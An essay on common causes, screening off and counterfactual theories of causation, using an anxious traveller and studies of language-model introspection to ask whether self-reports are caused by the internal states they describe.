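# Common causes, counterfactual dependence and the causal role of internal states

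## The question and the possible causal arrangements

A common cause is an earlier factor that produces two or more later ones, so that the later ones occur together even if none of them causes another. In the usual example, air pressure over a region drops, the mercury in a barometer falls, and a storm arrives shortly afterwards. The drop in pressure produces both the fall in the mercury and the storm, so the mercury can be used to predict the storm even though it does nothing to bring it on. Lewis (1973), in *Causation*, used a barometer to show that dependence can run one way only, from the pressure to the reading. The version with the storm is earlier, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) credits it to Richard Jeffrey. It counts against the idea that a cause is whatever its effect regularly follows.

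States inside a person raise the same problem. Suppose that a woman reads about a plane crash over breakfast, books a train that afternoon in place of her usual flight, and tells a friend in the evening, "I chose it because I was anxious." Suppose she really was anxious all day. Her anxiety may still have done no more to cause the booking than the mercury does to cause the storm, even though the anxiety, the booking and the remark fit together just as neatly. Separately, something other than the anxiety may have caused the remark.

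Four letters label the parts of such a case. U is the upstream cause (the crash story), S is the internal state (the anxiety), A is the action or output (the booking), and R is the report (the remark). A causal diagram joins these letters with arrows. An arrow from U to S means that U influences S without going through anything else in the diagram, and a missing arrow means that there is no such direct influence. S → A → R therefore means that the state affects the report only through the action. A diagram is a hypothesis about what causes what, and several diagrams can fit the same observations.

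Three questions then need separate answers: whether S causes A, whether S causes R, and whether R is good evidence about S. Answering one doesn't settle the others. Anxiety can make a man insist that he is perfectly calm, in which case his state causes his report, but anyone who believes the report is misled. The mercury is good evidence of a storm but has no influence on it. The woman also makes two claims in one sentence, that she was anxious and that her anxiety led to the choice, and the first may be true even if the second is false.

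### Five ways for a report and an action to agree

(1) The state causes both the action and the report.

```
A ← S → R
```

Her anxiety leads her to visit the railway's website and, in the evening, to mention that she is anxious. Here S is itself a common cause of A and R. Explaining the agreement between A and R by a common cause debunks the report only if that cause is something other than the state the speaker describes. If it is that state, a common cause is what one would hope to find. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, reason this way about language models, the programs behind chatbots. They count it in favour of a model's self-description if the description and the behaviour share a cause that lies close to both. This is evidence, not proof, since the shared cause might still be some U, and one needs a further reason to identify it with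 the reported state.

(2) The upstream cause produces the state, the action and the report, and the state is idle.

```
U → S
U → A
U → R
```

The crash story frightens her. It also triggers a habit she picked up from her parents, who always took the train after such news, and gives her a ready explanation, because people cite nerves in that situation. Without the fear, but with everything else in place, she would still book the same train and make the same remark. She was anxious, as she says, but the anxiety did not cause her to take the train. Philosophers call such a state epiphenomenal; Lewis describes an epiphenomenon as "a more or less inefficacious effect of some genuine cause". In this arrangement U also screens off S from A, which means that learning S does not change the probability of A for someone who already knows U.

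(3) The state causes the action, but the report comes from the upstream cause by another route.

```
U → S → A
U → R
```

This time her fear does cause the booking. But her remark comes from her general knowledge that crash stories make people nervous, and she would have made it even if this story hadn't frightened her. Everything she tells her friend is true, including the "because", even though her anxiety played no part in her telling it.

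(4) The speaker infers the report from the action.

```
S → A → R
```

She notices that she has paid more for a slower journey, wonders why anyone would do that, and concludes, without consulting her feelings, that she must have been anxious. Her friend could have drawn the same conclusion from the ticket. If she had booked the train because of a baggage strike and then forgotten about the strike, she would have mistakenly concluded that she had been anxious.

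(5) The report influences the action.

```
R → A
```

This arrangement requires a different order of events. At breakfast she announces that she is too anxious to fly, and in the afternoon she books the train, partly to keep her word. The diagram does not show what caused the announcement. She may have made it because she really was anxious, in which case S affects A through R, or because she wanted to sound interesting.

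| Arrangement | Does S cause A? | Does S cause R? | What R's value as evidence about S rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1) S causes A and R | Yes | Yes | How reliably S produces R |
| (2) U causes S, A and R | No | No | U producing S whenever it produces R |
| (3) U causes S and R; S causes A | Yes | No | U producing S whenever it produces R |
| (4) R inferred from A | Yes | Yes, through A | A seldom having other causes |
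| (5) R influences A | Only if S prompted R | Open | Whatever prompted R; its agreement with A adds nothing |

R and A would be expected to agree under all five arrangements, so their agreement does not show which one holds. Real cases may also combine several arrangements. The woman's anxiety and the stock explanation, for example, could both have contributed to her remark. *A Causal Theory of Knowing* (Goldman, 1967) offers a useful comparison, in which someone believes that there is a lake in a certain place, for reasons unconnected with the lake, and later goes there and sees it. The lake now helps to sustain the belief, much as a fifth leg helps to hold up a table that already stood on four. A state can support a report in the same way, in which case the report would still occur without the state, even though the state had contributed to it.

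### Language models in the same terms

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes what is likely to come next. It writes by adding one small piece at a time, processing the lengthened text before adding the next. The prompt is the text the model is given at the start. The weights are the model's parameters, numbers that are set by training and stay the same from one prompt to the next. Activations are the numbers the network computes while processing a particular input, so they vary with the prompt. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on chosen examples, and it changes the weights.

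In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) simplify the running of a model to a chain from input text to hidden states to output text. In this chain, S is somewhere in the hidden states (the activations), and A and R are both parts of the output. U may be the prompt or an earlier episode of fine-tuning, which affects the response to every later prompt.

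The model processes its own earlier text along with the prompt. A report that follows an answer in the same conversation can therefore derive from the answer (S → A → R), and an answer that follows a report can derive from the report (R → A). Atkinson and colleagues ruled out both routes by asking for choices and self-descriptions in separate conversations. This separation isn't fully possible with a person, who remembers her earlier choices.

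### Accurate reports and grounded reports

A report is accurate if it matches the state or disposition it describes, whatever the reason for the match. A report is grounded if the speaker makes it because the state is present, so that the report would change if the state alone changed.

A description or belief can be correct without being caused by what it is about. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) gives the example of a model that describes itself as "a transformer-based language model" (a transformer is the standard type of network for such models). The description is correct, but the model produces it because of its training, without inspecting its own architecture. Goldman has an older example about people. A mountain erupts, and someone later removes all the lava. A century later, a man who knows nothing of the eruption spreads lava around the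 countryside to make it look as if there had been a volcano. A traveller sees the lava and concludes that the mountain once erupted. He is right and has good evidence, but the eruption did not cause his belief, and Goldman denies that he knows it happened.

Papers use different terms for this distinction, which can mislead. Atkinson and colleagues use "faithfulness" for accuracy alone and "grounding" for the causal condition. Tang and colleagues call introspection faithful only if a model correctly reports an internal value both when the value arises naturally and when the researchers have replaced it with another. A model can therefore be faithful in Atkinson and colleagues' sense but not in Tang and colleagues' sense, and this was often true of the models that Tang and colleagues fine-tuned in the ordinary way.

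A barometer is grounded as a measure of air pressure because, as Lewis points out, the reading of a working instrument depends on the pressure over a whole range of alternatives. It is merely accurate as a sign of storms. In a pressurised aircraft cabin, it still measures the air around it correctly but no longer gives any warning of the weather outside.

Ungrounded reports can still be informative. Goldman himself denies that a fact must cause a person's belief before the person can know it, because people know some things about the future. If a man intends to go downtown on Monday and tells a friend so on Sunday, the friend can know that he will go, even though the trip did not cause the friend's belief. The man's intention caused both. A listener can similarly learn about S from a report caused by U, provided that U keeps the report correlated with S and the listener has some reason to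 think so. But the listener has no protection if U goes on producing the report and stops producing S.

Inference from one's own behaviour also poses a problem for the definition of grounding. If the woman's anxiety were different, her booking would be different, and so would her remark. Her report therefore counts as grounded, even though she only worked out that she was anxious from her ticket. Lindsey addresses this by adding a condition he calls internality, which requires that the state's influence on the report not pass through the model's own outputs. Researchers disagree about whether language models have any access to their states beyond what an observer could infer from the same behaviour, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the results so far as mixed.

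### Standing dispositions and momentary states

"Internal state" can mean a standing disposition to respond in a certain way across many occasions, such as being an anxious flyer, or the state present at one decision, such as being anxious at four o'clock with the booking page open. A self-report can be right about the disposition and wrong about the moment. The woman may know that she is an anxious flyer, but have felt calm that afternoon and taken the train because she wanted to see the coast. When her friend asks why she took the train, she says it was because she is an anxious flyer.

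The trait can itself be U. It makes her anxious on particular days, and over the years she has also learned from it what to say about herself. Her booking then comes from that day's anxiety, and her remark from what she has learned (U → S → A and U → R). She would be right nearly every time, even though the day's anxiety had no effect on what she said.

The two also call for different evidence. A disposition is revealed by many choices. Atkinson and colleagues train a model to choose between, for example, washing machines on behalf of a fictitious Gregor Samsa, who attaches a fixed importance to features such as noise level and price. They estimate each feature's weight from a large number of the model's choices, then compare it with the average weight the model reports when asked directly. A close match means that the model describes its general tendency correctly. The match alone doesn't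 show what determined the choice between one particular pair of machines, which may have been the noise level or an accident of wording in the prompt.

In a language model, this distinction roughly corresponds to a physical one. A learned disposition persists in the weights, while the state at one decision exists only in the activations for that input. The correspondence is only rough because a prompt can also give a model a tendency that lasts for a single conversation without changing the weights.

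## How a shared cause produces a correlation, and how to detect it

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach turned the idea of a common cause into a general principle in *The Direction of Time*, published in 1956, after his death. *The Principle of Common Cause and Indeterminism* (San Pedro and Suárez, 2008) quotes his informal version: "If an improbable coincidence has occurred, there must exist a common cause."

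The precise version concerns probabilities. S and A are positively correlated if P(S and A) is greater than P(S) × P(A), the value it would have if they were independent. According to the principle, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) states it, such a correlation arises because S causes A, because A causes S, or because some earlier U causes both. In the last case U must meet four conditions, in which the upright bar means "given":

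```
(i)    P(S and A | U)      =  P(S | U) × P(A | U)
(ii)   P(S and A | not-U)  =  P(S | not-U) × P(A | not-U)
(iii)  P(S | U)  >  P(S | not-U)
(iv)   P(A | U)  >  P(A | not-U)
```

Condition (i) requires the woman's anxiety and her booking to be independent on days when she reads a crash story. Equivalently, P(A | S, U) equals P(A | U), so U screens off S from A. Condition (ii) requires the same independence on days without a crash story, and it does not follow from (i). If storm warnings sometimes frightened her and also led her to book the train for reasons other than fear, but only on days without a crash story, (i) would hold and (ii) would fail. In *As Time Goes By*, Glymour finds that Reichenbach used "screening off" for both the weaker and the stronger requirement. Conditions (iii) and (iv) require that U make S and A each more likely, as one would expect of a cause of both.

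The four conditions together entail that S and A are correlated. They also fix the size of the correlation, by a formula that follows from a proof in Mazzola (2013), *Correlations, Deviations and Expectations*:

```
P(S and A) − P(S) × P(A)
   =  P(U) × P(not-U) × [P(S | U) − P(S | not-U)] × [P(A | U) − P(A | not-U)]
```

If U always occurs, P(not-U) is zero, so the whole product is zero and U produces no correlation. An episode of fine-tuning can therefore serve as U only if we compare models that went through it with models that did not.

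Reichenbach's principle applies to kinds of event, not to what happened on a given day. He imagined a touring theatre company whose two leads tend to fall ill on the same nights because they eat at the same restaurants. With the probabilities in the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, both are ill on 7.3% of nights, compared with 2.9% if their illnesses were independent. But tainted food is present on only about 88% of the nights when both are ill, and on the rest they have fallen ill separately.

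The four conditions also do not define a common cause. *Common Confusions Involving the Common Cause Principle*, a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy supplement, states that some common causes fail the conditions and that some things that meet them are not common causes. Suppose a newsagent's ledger records without error whether the woman bought the paper with the crash story, and she always reads what she buys. The ledger entry then meets all four conditions, but it causes neither her anxiety nor her booking.

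### A fork and a chain with the same data

The woman reads a crash story (U) on half of 1,000 comparable days. She is anxious (S) with probability 0.9 on days when she reads one and 0.1 on the other days. She books a train (A) with the same two probabilities, and S and A are independent given U. The causal diagram is a fork, S ← U → A, in which her anxiety has no effect on whether she books.

```
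P(S)          =  0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1              =  0.5      (and the same for A)
P(S and A)    =  0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1  =  0.41
P(A | S)      =  0.41 / 0.5                         =  0.82
P(A | not-S)  =  (0.5 − 0.41) / 0.5                 =  0.18
```

If S and A were independent, P(S and A) would be 0.25. Mazzola's formula gives the excess of 0.16 (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8). Someone who recorded only her moods and her tickets would find that she books a train on 82% of anxious days and 18% of calm ones, and would very likely conclude that anxiety causes her to book trains.

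In fact the anxiety is only a sign that she has read a crash story. On an anxious day the probability that she has read one is 0.9, so the probability of a booking is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, which is 0.82 again. Inferring the cause of S from S works well for prediction, though it may not show what S does. If we already know that she read the story, the probability of a booking is 0.9 whether she is anxious or calm, so knowing her mood doesn't improve the prediction.

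In a chain, U → S → A, the story affects her booking only through the anxiety. Suppose U affects S as before, and she books a train with probability 0.82 when anxious and 0.18 when calm. On average, the mood-and-ticket diary then has the same counts as for the fork, with 410 days of both anxiety and a booking, 410 of neither, 90 of anxiety alone and 90 of a booking alone. A longer diary would estimate these four frequencies more precisely, but it would not distinguish the fork from the chain unless it also recorded U.

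| Kind of day | Days | Bookings in the fork | Bookings in the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash story, anxious | 450 | 405 (90%) | 369 (82%) |
| Crash story, calm | 50 | 45 (90%) | 9 (18%) |
| No crash story, anxious | 50 | 5 (10%) | 41 (82%) |
| No crash story, calm | 450 | 45 (10%) | 81 (18%) |

P(A | S, U) is 0.9 in the fork and 0.82 in the chain, a gap that a short record could easily miss. The difference is far larger on the 100 days when the story and the anxiety come apart. If she reads the story and stays calm, the fork predicts a booking nine times in ten and the chain fewer than two times in ten. (Setting S from outside would also separate the two diagrams, since it would change A only in the chain.)

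### The causal Markov condition

The causal Markov condition extends Reichenbach's idea to diagrams of any size. It says that each variable, given its direct causes in the diagram, is independent of every other variable except its own effects, near or remote. In the fork, the only direct cause of A is U, so S is irrelevant to A for anyone who knows U. In the chain, the only direct cause of A is S, and U becomes irrelevant once S is known. The table bears this out, since in the chain she books on 82% of anxious days with or without a story. The condition also lets one build the probability of any combination of events from one factor per variable:

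```
Fork:   P(U, S, A)  =  P(U) × P(S | U) × P(A | U)
Chain:  P(U, S, A)  =  P(U) × P(S | U) × P(A | S)
```

One normally expects the Markov condition to hold only if the diagram includes every common cause of any two of its variables. Judea Pearl and Thomas Verma proved a theorem that supports the condition. Suppose that the direct causes of each variable, plus an error term for everything the diagram omits, determine its value. If the error terms are independent of one another, the Markov condition follows. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the reason for expecting the error terms to be independent is that they have no causal connection, and this reasoning already assumes Reichenbach's principle. The theorem shows how the Markov condition is related to the independence of the error terms, but it cannot prove either assumption.

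Different diagrams can imply the same independences. If S and A are correlated but independent given U, three diagrams fit:

```
S ← U → A
S → U → A
A → U → S
```

In the chain S → U → A, the state causes the action by way of U, so finding that U screens off S from A doesn't prove that S has no effect on A. One also needs to know that U came before S. The order is easy to establish when U is a newspaper read at breakfast, but harder when U is itself in the head, such as an unconscious appraisal that may come before or after the conscious feeling.

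Screening off can also happen by accident. If anxiety made a booking more likely by one route and less likely by another, and the two effects cancelled, S would look irrelevant to A given U even though it affects A by both routes. Researchers who infer diagrams from data usually assume that such cancellations do not occur, an assumption they call the faithfulness condition. This is unrelated to the faithfulness of reports.

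### Where screening off misleads

The most obvious difficulty is that U may be unmeasured. Mathematical results also show that, for any correlation in ordinary probability theory, one can enlarge the set of events to include a common cause that meets all four of Reichenbach's conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that the principle is unfalsifiable without further restrictions on what may count as a cause. Data on S and A alone can therefore never exclude a hidden U, though it may be far-fetched.

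Measuring U coarsely can mislead a researcher more than not measuring it, because she believes she has dealt with the problem. Suppose half of crash stories are brief and half are vivid. A brief story gives S and A a probability of 0.5 each, and a vivid one gives them 0.9 each, independently in both cases. The researcher records only whether the woman read a story. On the days she read one, P(S) and P(A) are both 0.7, while P(S and A) is (0.25 + 0.81) / 2, or 0.53. The woman therefore books on 76% of the anxious days and 57% of the calm ones. Her anxiety still has no effect on booking, but it indicates that the story was probably vivid. An overlooked second common cause would leave the same kind of correlation. A correlation that remains after controlling for U is therefore only weak evidence that S causes A.

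Selection can create a correlation where there was none. Suppose that feeling anxious and taking the train are independent among a radio station's listeners, each with probability 0.5, and that the station invites calls from anyone who felt anxious or took the train. Every calm caller took the train, but only half of the anxious callers did, so anxiety appears to make callers less likely to take the train. Selection can also produce a positive correlation. If an interviewer discards accounts that make no sense to her, such as those of anxious people who flew, feelings and actions will match more often in the accounts she keeps than in the full set.

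The diagram is S → C ← A, where C is inclusion in the sample. The pattern is the reverse of a fork's, because S and A are independent until one looks only at cases with a particular value of C. Statisticians call this effect Berkson's paradox, after a 1946 paper on hospital data. Glymour notes that Reichenbach ran into it and wrongly thought it unusual. Because of Berkson's paradox, holding more things fixed isn't always safer. Doing so removes a misleading correlation if the thing held fixed is a common cause, but can create one if it is a common effect.

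Some common causes may fail to screen off even when measured perfectly. San Pedro and Suárez analyse an example from Bas van Fraassen, in which a particle strikes an atom and the atom emits two new particles. Because the collision conserves momentum, the direction of one particle fixes the direction of the other. Suppose that the pair of directions is random, and that one particular pair has probability *r*. Each particle then takes its direction in that pair with probability *r*, and both do so together with probability *r*. Screening off would require the joint probability to be *r* × *r*. Wesley Salmon introduced the term "interactive fork" for common causes that fail to screen off in this way.

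A psychological version of this case would worry anyone using the test. Suppose that a crash story, by pure chance, sets off both fear and booking on 80% of occasions and neither on the other 20%. Given the story, she books whenever she is afraid and never when she is calm, just as she would if the fear caused the booking. How serious this is depends on whether the chance is real. If some further event settles the outcome, such as whether she pictures herself on board, then that event screens off S from A, and the test failed only because U was too coarse. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, classical physics describes no chancy processes governed by conservation laws, but quantum mechanics does on some interpretations. The problem is also limited, since San Pedro and Suárez show that a chancy common cause with two possible values must fail to screen off perfectly correlated effects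 but may screen off imperfectly correlated ones.

The most discussed counterexample comes from Elliott Sober's *Venetian sea levels, British bread prices* (2001), which describes two quantities that have both risen over time for unrelated reasons. In his invented figures for eight years, the sea level rises from 22 to 31 and the price of bread from 4 to 20. Both are below their averages in the first four years and above them in the last four. Each is thus above average with probability 1/2, and both are above average together with probability 1/2, where independence would give 1/4. The two are correlated, but neither causes the other and nobody would suggest a common cause.

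Sober's critics disagree about where his example goes wrong. San Pedro's *Venetian Sea Levels, British Bread Prices* reports Kevin Hoover's reply that the figures show an association in a sample, not a correlation in the underlying probabilities, and that the principle covers only the latter. Eight successive years are not eight independent draws from one stable distribution, because a high sea one year makes a high sea likely the next. But illness also lasts from one day to the next, so a strict ban on such data would rule out Reichenbach's own example of the theatre company. Daniel Steel accepted that the correlation is genuine. Two quantities that are independent within each of two periods can be dependent when the data from both periods are combined. He therefore held that the principle does not apply to quantities that drift over time, and that Sober's case is a real counterexample to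 the principle as Reichenbach stated it.

San Pedro suggests adding the date to the record. Given that a year falls in the later half, the probabilities of a high sea, of expensive bread, and of both together are all 1, so the correlation disappears. He admits that he cannot see how a date could be a cause, and concludes that the correlation is an artefact of how one models the data and needs no causal explanation. Reiss (2007), in *Time series, nonsense correlations and the principle of the common cause*, finds problems both with attempts to explain away the example and with attempts to show that it has no practical consequences. He recasts the principle as a fallible rule of inference, which seems right here. If a man has grown steadily more anxious over ten years while his town's rail service has steadily improved, his anxiety and his train journeys will be correlated, but searching for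 a hidden common cause U would be a waste of time.

Quantum mechanics predicts, and experiments confirm, correlations between measurements on particles so far apart that one measurement could affect the other only through an influence travelling faster than light. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, ruling out common causes for these correlations requires assuming that such causes would act locally and would not influence what the experimenters choose to measure.

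### When the upstream cause leaves nothing to chance

The best evidence in the table comes from the 100 days with a crash story or anxiety but not both. There would be only 10 such days if the probability of S were 0.99 with U and 0.01 without it, and none if U fixed S exactly. If U also fixed A exactly, the record would consist of 500 days with story, anxiety and booking and 500 days with none of them. Both the fork and the chain predict this record. The probability of a booking on a day with a story and no anxiety would distinguish them, but it cannot be estimated from this record, which contains no such days.

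The equation for screening off holds trivially in this limit, because every probability in it is 0 or 1. U screens off S from A, and S also screens off U from A. Glymour quotes a passage in which Reichenbach requires certain probabilities to be less than 1, to prevent screening off from holding trivially. San Pedro's use of the date has the same weakness, because nothing varies within either half of Sober's eight years.

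A language model run without random sampling is a case of this kind. At each step it picks the most probable next piece of text, so the prompt and the weights together determine every activation and every word of the output, apart from small rounding differences in the hardware. If U is the whole prompt, S never varies while U stays the same, so observation alone cannot show what A would have been with the same prompt and a different S.

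A researcher can restore variation by treating only part of the prompt as U, such as whether it mentions a plane crash, and letting the rest of the wording vary. But that wording also affects both the state and the output, so it becomes an unmeasured common cause. Random sampling has limited use because it chooses each piece of text after the network has computed the activations for that step. The activations that precede the first piece of the answer are therefore the same on every run with the same prompt. Later activations do differ between runs, but only because the model is by then processing different text that it generated. Recording more activations on more prompts adds no case in which the same input led to a different state.

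## What counterfactual dependence shows about causation

The question of what A would have been with the same U and a different S is about something that did not happen, but people ask questions like it whenever they look for a cause. Broadbent (2007), in *A Reverse Counterfactual Analysis of Causation*, imagines a pool player who misses a shot. His opponent blames drink, because the player would have made the shot sober, while the player blames a slope in the table, because he would have made it on a level one. Both are using what lawyers call the but-for test, by which one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. Both may be right, since a missed shot can depend on many things. A friend who wonders whether anxiety led the woman to book the train might apply the same test by asking whether she would have booked it if she had been calm.

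A depends counterfactually on S when A would not have occurred had S not occurred. David Hume suggested in 1748 that causation is this kind of dependence: "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed". He offered this as a restatement of his view that causes are regularly followed by their effects, which is a different idea. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), Hume's empiricist successors did not pursue the suggestion, chiefly because they found statements about unrealised possibilities obscure. Lewis's 1973 paper developed it into a theory.

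### Closest worlds and chains of dependence

In philosophy, a possible world is a complete way things could have gone. Lewis assumes that some possible worlds resemble ours more than others do, and he calls the more similar ones closer. "If S had not occurred, A would not have occurred" is then true if some world with neither S nor A is closer to ours than any world with A but without S. In the example of the anxious woman, we check whether she books the train in the closest worlds where she is not anxious. Lewis does not define similarity, but he compares it to the way we judge people alike overall, by balancing many respects. He accepts that it is vague because he thinks causation is vague too. Laws of nature count heavily toward similarity but are not always decisive, so a world that breaks one of our laws in a small way may be closer than a world that keeps them all and has a different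 history.

Causal dependence is a relation between particular events. It requires two counterfactuals to be true: A would have occurred if S had, and A would not have occurred if S had not. When both events did occur, the first holds automatically, because no other world is as close to ours as ours is, so only the second needs checking. The events must also be distinct, meaning that neither is part of the other or implies it. Saying "Hello" loudly requires saying "Hello", for example, but saying it does not cause saying it loudly. The same problem arises with states of mind if a psychologist counts avoiding aeroplanes as part of being anxious about flying. The booking then depends on the anxiety partly by definition, and that dependence is not evidence of causation.

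Finally, Lewis says that S causes A if a chain of actual events runs from S to A, each depending causally on the one before. A single step of dependence is a chain, so dependence is enough for causation, but A does not have to depend on S directly. He also does not pick out one event as *the* cause. The successful payment and the opening of the railway line were also causes of the booking, so the claim that the anxiety was one of them is fairly modest, though it may still be false.

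### The problem of epiphenomena

Take the arrangement in which the crash story produces both the anxiety and the booking and the anxiety is idle. Suppose further that, given the laws and the circumstances, the story could not have failed to make her anxious, and nothing else would have led her to book a train. The following argument then looks sound:

```
Step 1:      If S had not occurred, U would not have occurred.
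Step 2:      If U had not occurred, A would not have occurred.
Conclusion:  If S had not occurred, A would not have occurred.
```

The idle anxiety and the booking are distinct and both occurred, so Lewis's own theory would count the anxiety as a cause of the booking. Requiring causes to come before their effects would not rule this out, because the anxiety came before the booking.

Counterfactuals do not always link up in this way, but Lewis (2004, first published in 2000) notes in *Causation as Influence* that a closely related pattern is valid. If U would not have occurred without S, and A would not have occurred if neither S nor U had, then A would not have occurred without S. The second premise is true in this example, because a woman with neither the fear nor the story has no reason to take the train. The fault must therefore lie in Step 1.

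Lewis denies Step 1. Without the anxiety, the crash story would still have occurred just as it did, and the woman would have read it and stayed calm. She would still have gone to the railway's website out of the habit she got from her parents. Her booking does not depend on her anxiety, so the theory gives the right answer.

Step 1 is a backtracking counterfactual, one that reasons from a supposed change back to a change in its causes. People often reason this way, and sensibly. A colleague who knows how she reacts to such stories might say, "If she'd been calm at lunch, she wouldn't have seen the paper." Lewis accepts such talk in general, but not when we are trying to find out what caused what. He draws a comparison with asking what Caesar would have done in command in Korea, where we can keep either Caesar's military knowledge or the weapons of the Korean War. Similarly, if we suppose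 that a barometer had not fallen, we can keep either the earlier weather or the laws that connect the weather to the reading. For questions of causation, Lewis keeps the earlier history, even if a law has to be broken.

### How a late violation keeps the past in place

Lewis thought that backward causation was conceivable, and that a good theory should explain why it does not seem to happen. So he tried to show from the ranking of worlds that the past stays fixed, rather than simply assume it. Elga's *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence* sets out the two main rules for this ranking. The first priority is to avoid big, widespread and varied violations of our laws. The second is to make the region of space and time that exactly matches our world as large as possible. Lewis calls a violation a miracle, meaning only an event in the imagined world that our laws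 forbid.

If the laws are deterministic, the state of the world at one time fixes its state at every other time. There are then several ways to imagine the woman calm at noon.

- No law is broken. Because the laws are deterministic, a world that differs from ours at noon must differ at all times, back to the beginning, and nothing in it matches exactly.
- A few neurons misfire before breakfast and she leaves the newspaper in the shop. The world matches ours until then, but it contains neither the story nor the anxiety, and she books no train.
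- A few neurons misfire just after she has read the story, and the fear never takes hold. The world matches ours for a little longer, and the match includes the story.

The last of these worlds is the closest, because its violation is no larger than the second's and it matches actual history for longer. After the violation, the ordinary laws hold, so she books the train if the story also triggers her habit, and flies as usual if the story works only through her anxiety. A single rule therefore separates the fork from the chain, provided that a small, late violation can remove S without changing U.

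### Barker's slabs

That proviso can fail. Barker points out in *Counterfactual Analyses of Causation* that S can never vanish from an otherwise unchanged world. The imagined world always differs from the actual one for a short time beforehand, which he calls the transition zone, and something that matters may be missing during that time.

He first sets aside cases that Lewis's followers can handle. If a working barometer had not read 1,000 millibars, it would not have been working properly, which seems to make the reading a cause of the barometer's working properly. Helen Beebee replies that working properly is a disposition, not an event. Similarly, if Smith had not been president in 2000, she would not have won the election the year before, but being president consists partly in having been elected, so the presidency and the victory are not distinct.

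Neither answer helps with his own example. A lead slab hangs from a copper wire inside a metal cylinder, barely touching an iron slab beneath it that is held up by solder bonds. At midnight the wire breaks, the lead slab presses down on the iron one, the solder gives way, and both slabs descend 20 centimetres. There are two worlds to compare in which the iron slab does not descend. In the first, the wire holds, which takes a tiny violation of law. In the second, the wire breaks and the lead slab passes straight through the iron one, which takes millions of violations and matches actual history for only a few instants longer. Under Lewis's rules, the first world is closer to the actual one, and in that world the lead slab does not descend either. The theory therefore implies that the iron slab's descent caused the lead slab's.

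Barker then adds a third slab, which arms connect to the upper one, with springs that delay it slightly. The case now has the same structure as the woman's:

```
U: upper slab descends  →  S: lower slab descends
U: upper slab descends  →  A: third slab descends, a moment later
```

By the same reasoning, without S the wire would have held, so U would have been absent, and therefore A too. A thus depends on S, which comes before A but does nothing to produce it. Lewis rejected this backtracking argument, but here his own ranking of worlds supports it. Barker cites a less contrived example from Daniel Hausman, in which George jumps off a bridge and plunges into the river. Once George is in the air, only something like the sudden appearance of a raft could prevent the plunge. The smallest change that would prevent it is George changing his mind on the bridge, so if he had not plunged into the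 river, he would not have jumped.

A defender could change the ranking of worlds. Barker has been using a rule he calls Min-Miracle, because it keeps violations small even if that means slightly less matching history. Under the alternative, Max-Match, a world with slightly more matching history counts as equally close even if its violations are much larger, as long as they are not widespread and varied. The closest worlds then include one in which the upper slab descends by passing through the lower one, so the spurious dependence disappears. But anyone who accepts this must also accept that, if the lower slab had not descended, the reason might have been that the upper slab went right through it. Few people who deny that the lower slab moved the upper one have that possibility in mind.

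Max-Match also removes dependences that the theory needs. Suppose both slabs have small steel spikes in matching positions, and the lower slab's spikes scratch the cylinder as it descends. The descent caused the scratches, and the theory gives this result under Min-Miracle, because without the descent there would have been no scratches. Under Max-Match, the closest worlds without the descent include some in which the upper slab passes through the lower one and its spikes make the same scratches, so it is no longer true that the cylinder would have been unscratched. Min-Miracle therefore yields a true causal claim along with a false one, while Max-Match yields neither. One could use a different ranking for each question, but Barker sees nothing in the questions themselves that determines which one to use.

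For practical purposes, stipulating that U stays as it was partly solves the problem. If the upper slab descends while the lower one somehow stays still, the third slab still descends because it hangs from the upper one, which is the right result. The stipulation helps less with the scratches, because it doesn't settle what the spikes of an interpenetrating slab would do. It also gives up Lewis's ambition, since he hoped the ranking would keep U in place without anyone having to name it in advance.

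The objection matters most where U and S are tightly linked. Much happens in a person's brain between reading a story and being afraid, so it is easy to imagine a small failure late in the process. This is harder to imagine in a language model, whose state may consist of thousands of numbers calculated from the prompt. Altering all of them would take many violations, while a slip of the user's finger that left the plane crash out of the prompt would take far fewer. Min-Miracle might then favour the world with a different prompt, and the output would seem to depend on the state even if the state contributed nothing to it.

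Barker finds a related problem in probabilistic versions of the theory, on which a cause raises the chance of its effect. In his example, he strikes a match, which gives it a 62% chance of lighting, including a small chance that it lights by itself. In some of the closest worlds where he does not strike it, an unusual brain state precedes the omission and happens to switch on a machine that heats the room, giving the match a 90% chance of lighting by itself. Compared with those worlds, striking the match made it less likely to light, even though the strike did light it. If the comparison is instead with the worlds where the chance is lowest, a snap of the fingers can count as the cause of a fire that someone else lit.

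In each of these examples, whatever prevents S also has other effects. If only a strong sedative could have kept the woman calm, and it would have left her too drowsy to use the website, then without the anxiety she would not have made the booking. Her drowsiness would explain that even if the anxiety had played no part in causing the booking.

### Elga's egg

Elga raises a different objection to Lewis's ranking. At 8:00 Gretta cracks an egg into a hot pan, and by 8:05 it has cooked. Suppose she had not cracked it. Lewis wants the closest such world to match ours until shortly before 8:00 and then diverge. Another such world differs from ours before 8:05 and matches it perfectly from then on. Lewis thought this second world would need an enormous violation of our laws, because all the traces of the cracking would have to be faked at 8:05, including Gretta's memory of it, the egg in the pan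 and perhaps a neighbour's video.

Elga replies that a tiny violation is enough. If we run the laws backwards from the state of the world at 8:05, the egg uncooks, and then vibrations in the pan and waves in the air converge at exactly the right moment to throw it back up into its shell. This requires the molecules to be coordinated extremely precisely. If we shift a few molecules in the pan at the start of the backward run, they knock their neighbours off course, the disturbance spreads, and the converging waves never form. The egg then stays in the pan, and as we go further back in time it cools and eventually rots.

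Viewed forward in time, this is a world in which a puddle of rotten slime slowly turned into a cooked egg and Gretta never cracked anything. Her memory and the neighbour's film are also misleading and arose by similar freak processes. Yet the laws are broken only in one small patch of the pan at 8:05, and from then on the world is exactly like ours. Lewis's two rules give no reason to rank it below the world he wanted. Elga adds that shattering glass and milk mixing into coffee are just as sensitive as the egg.

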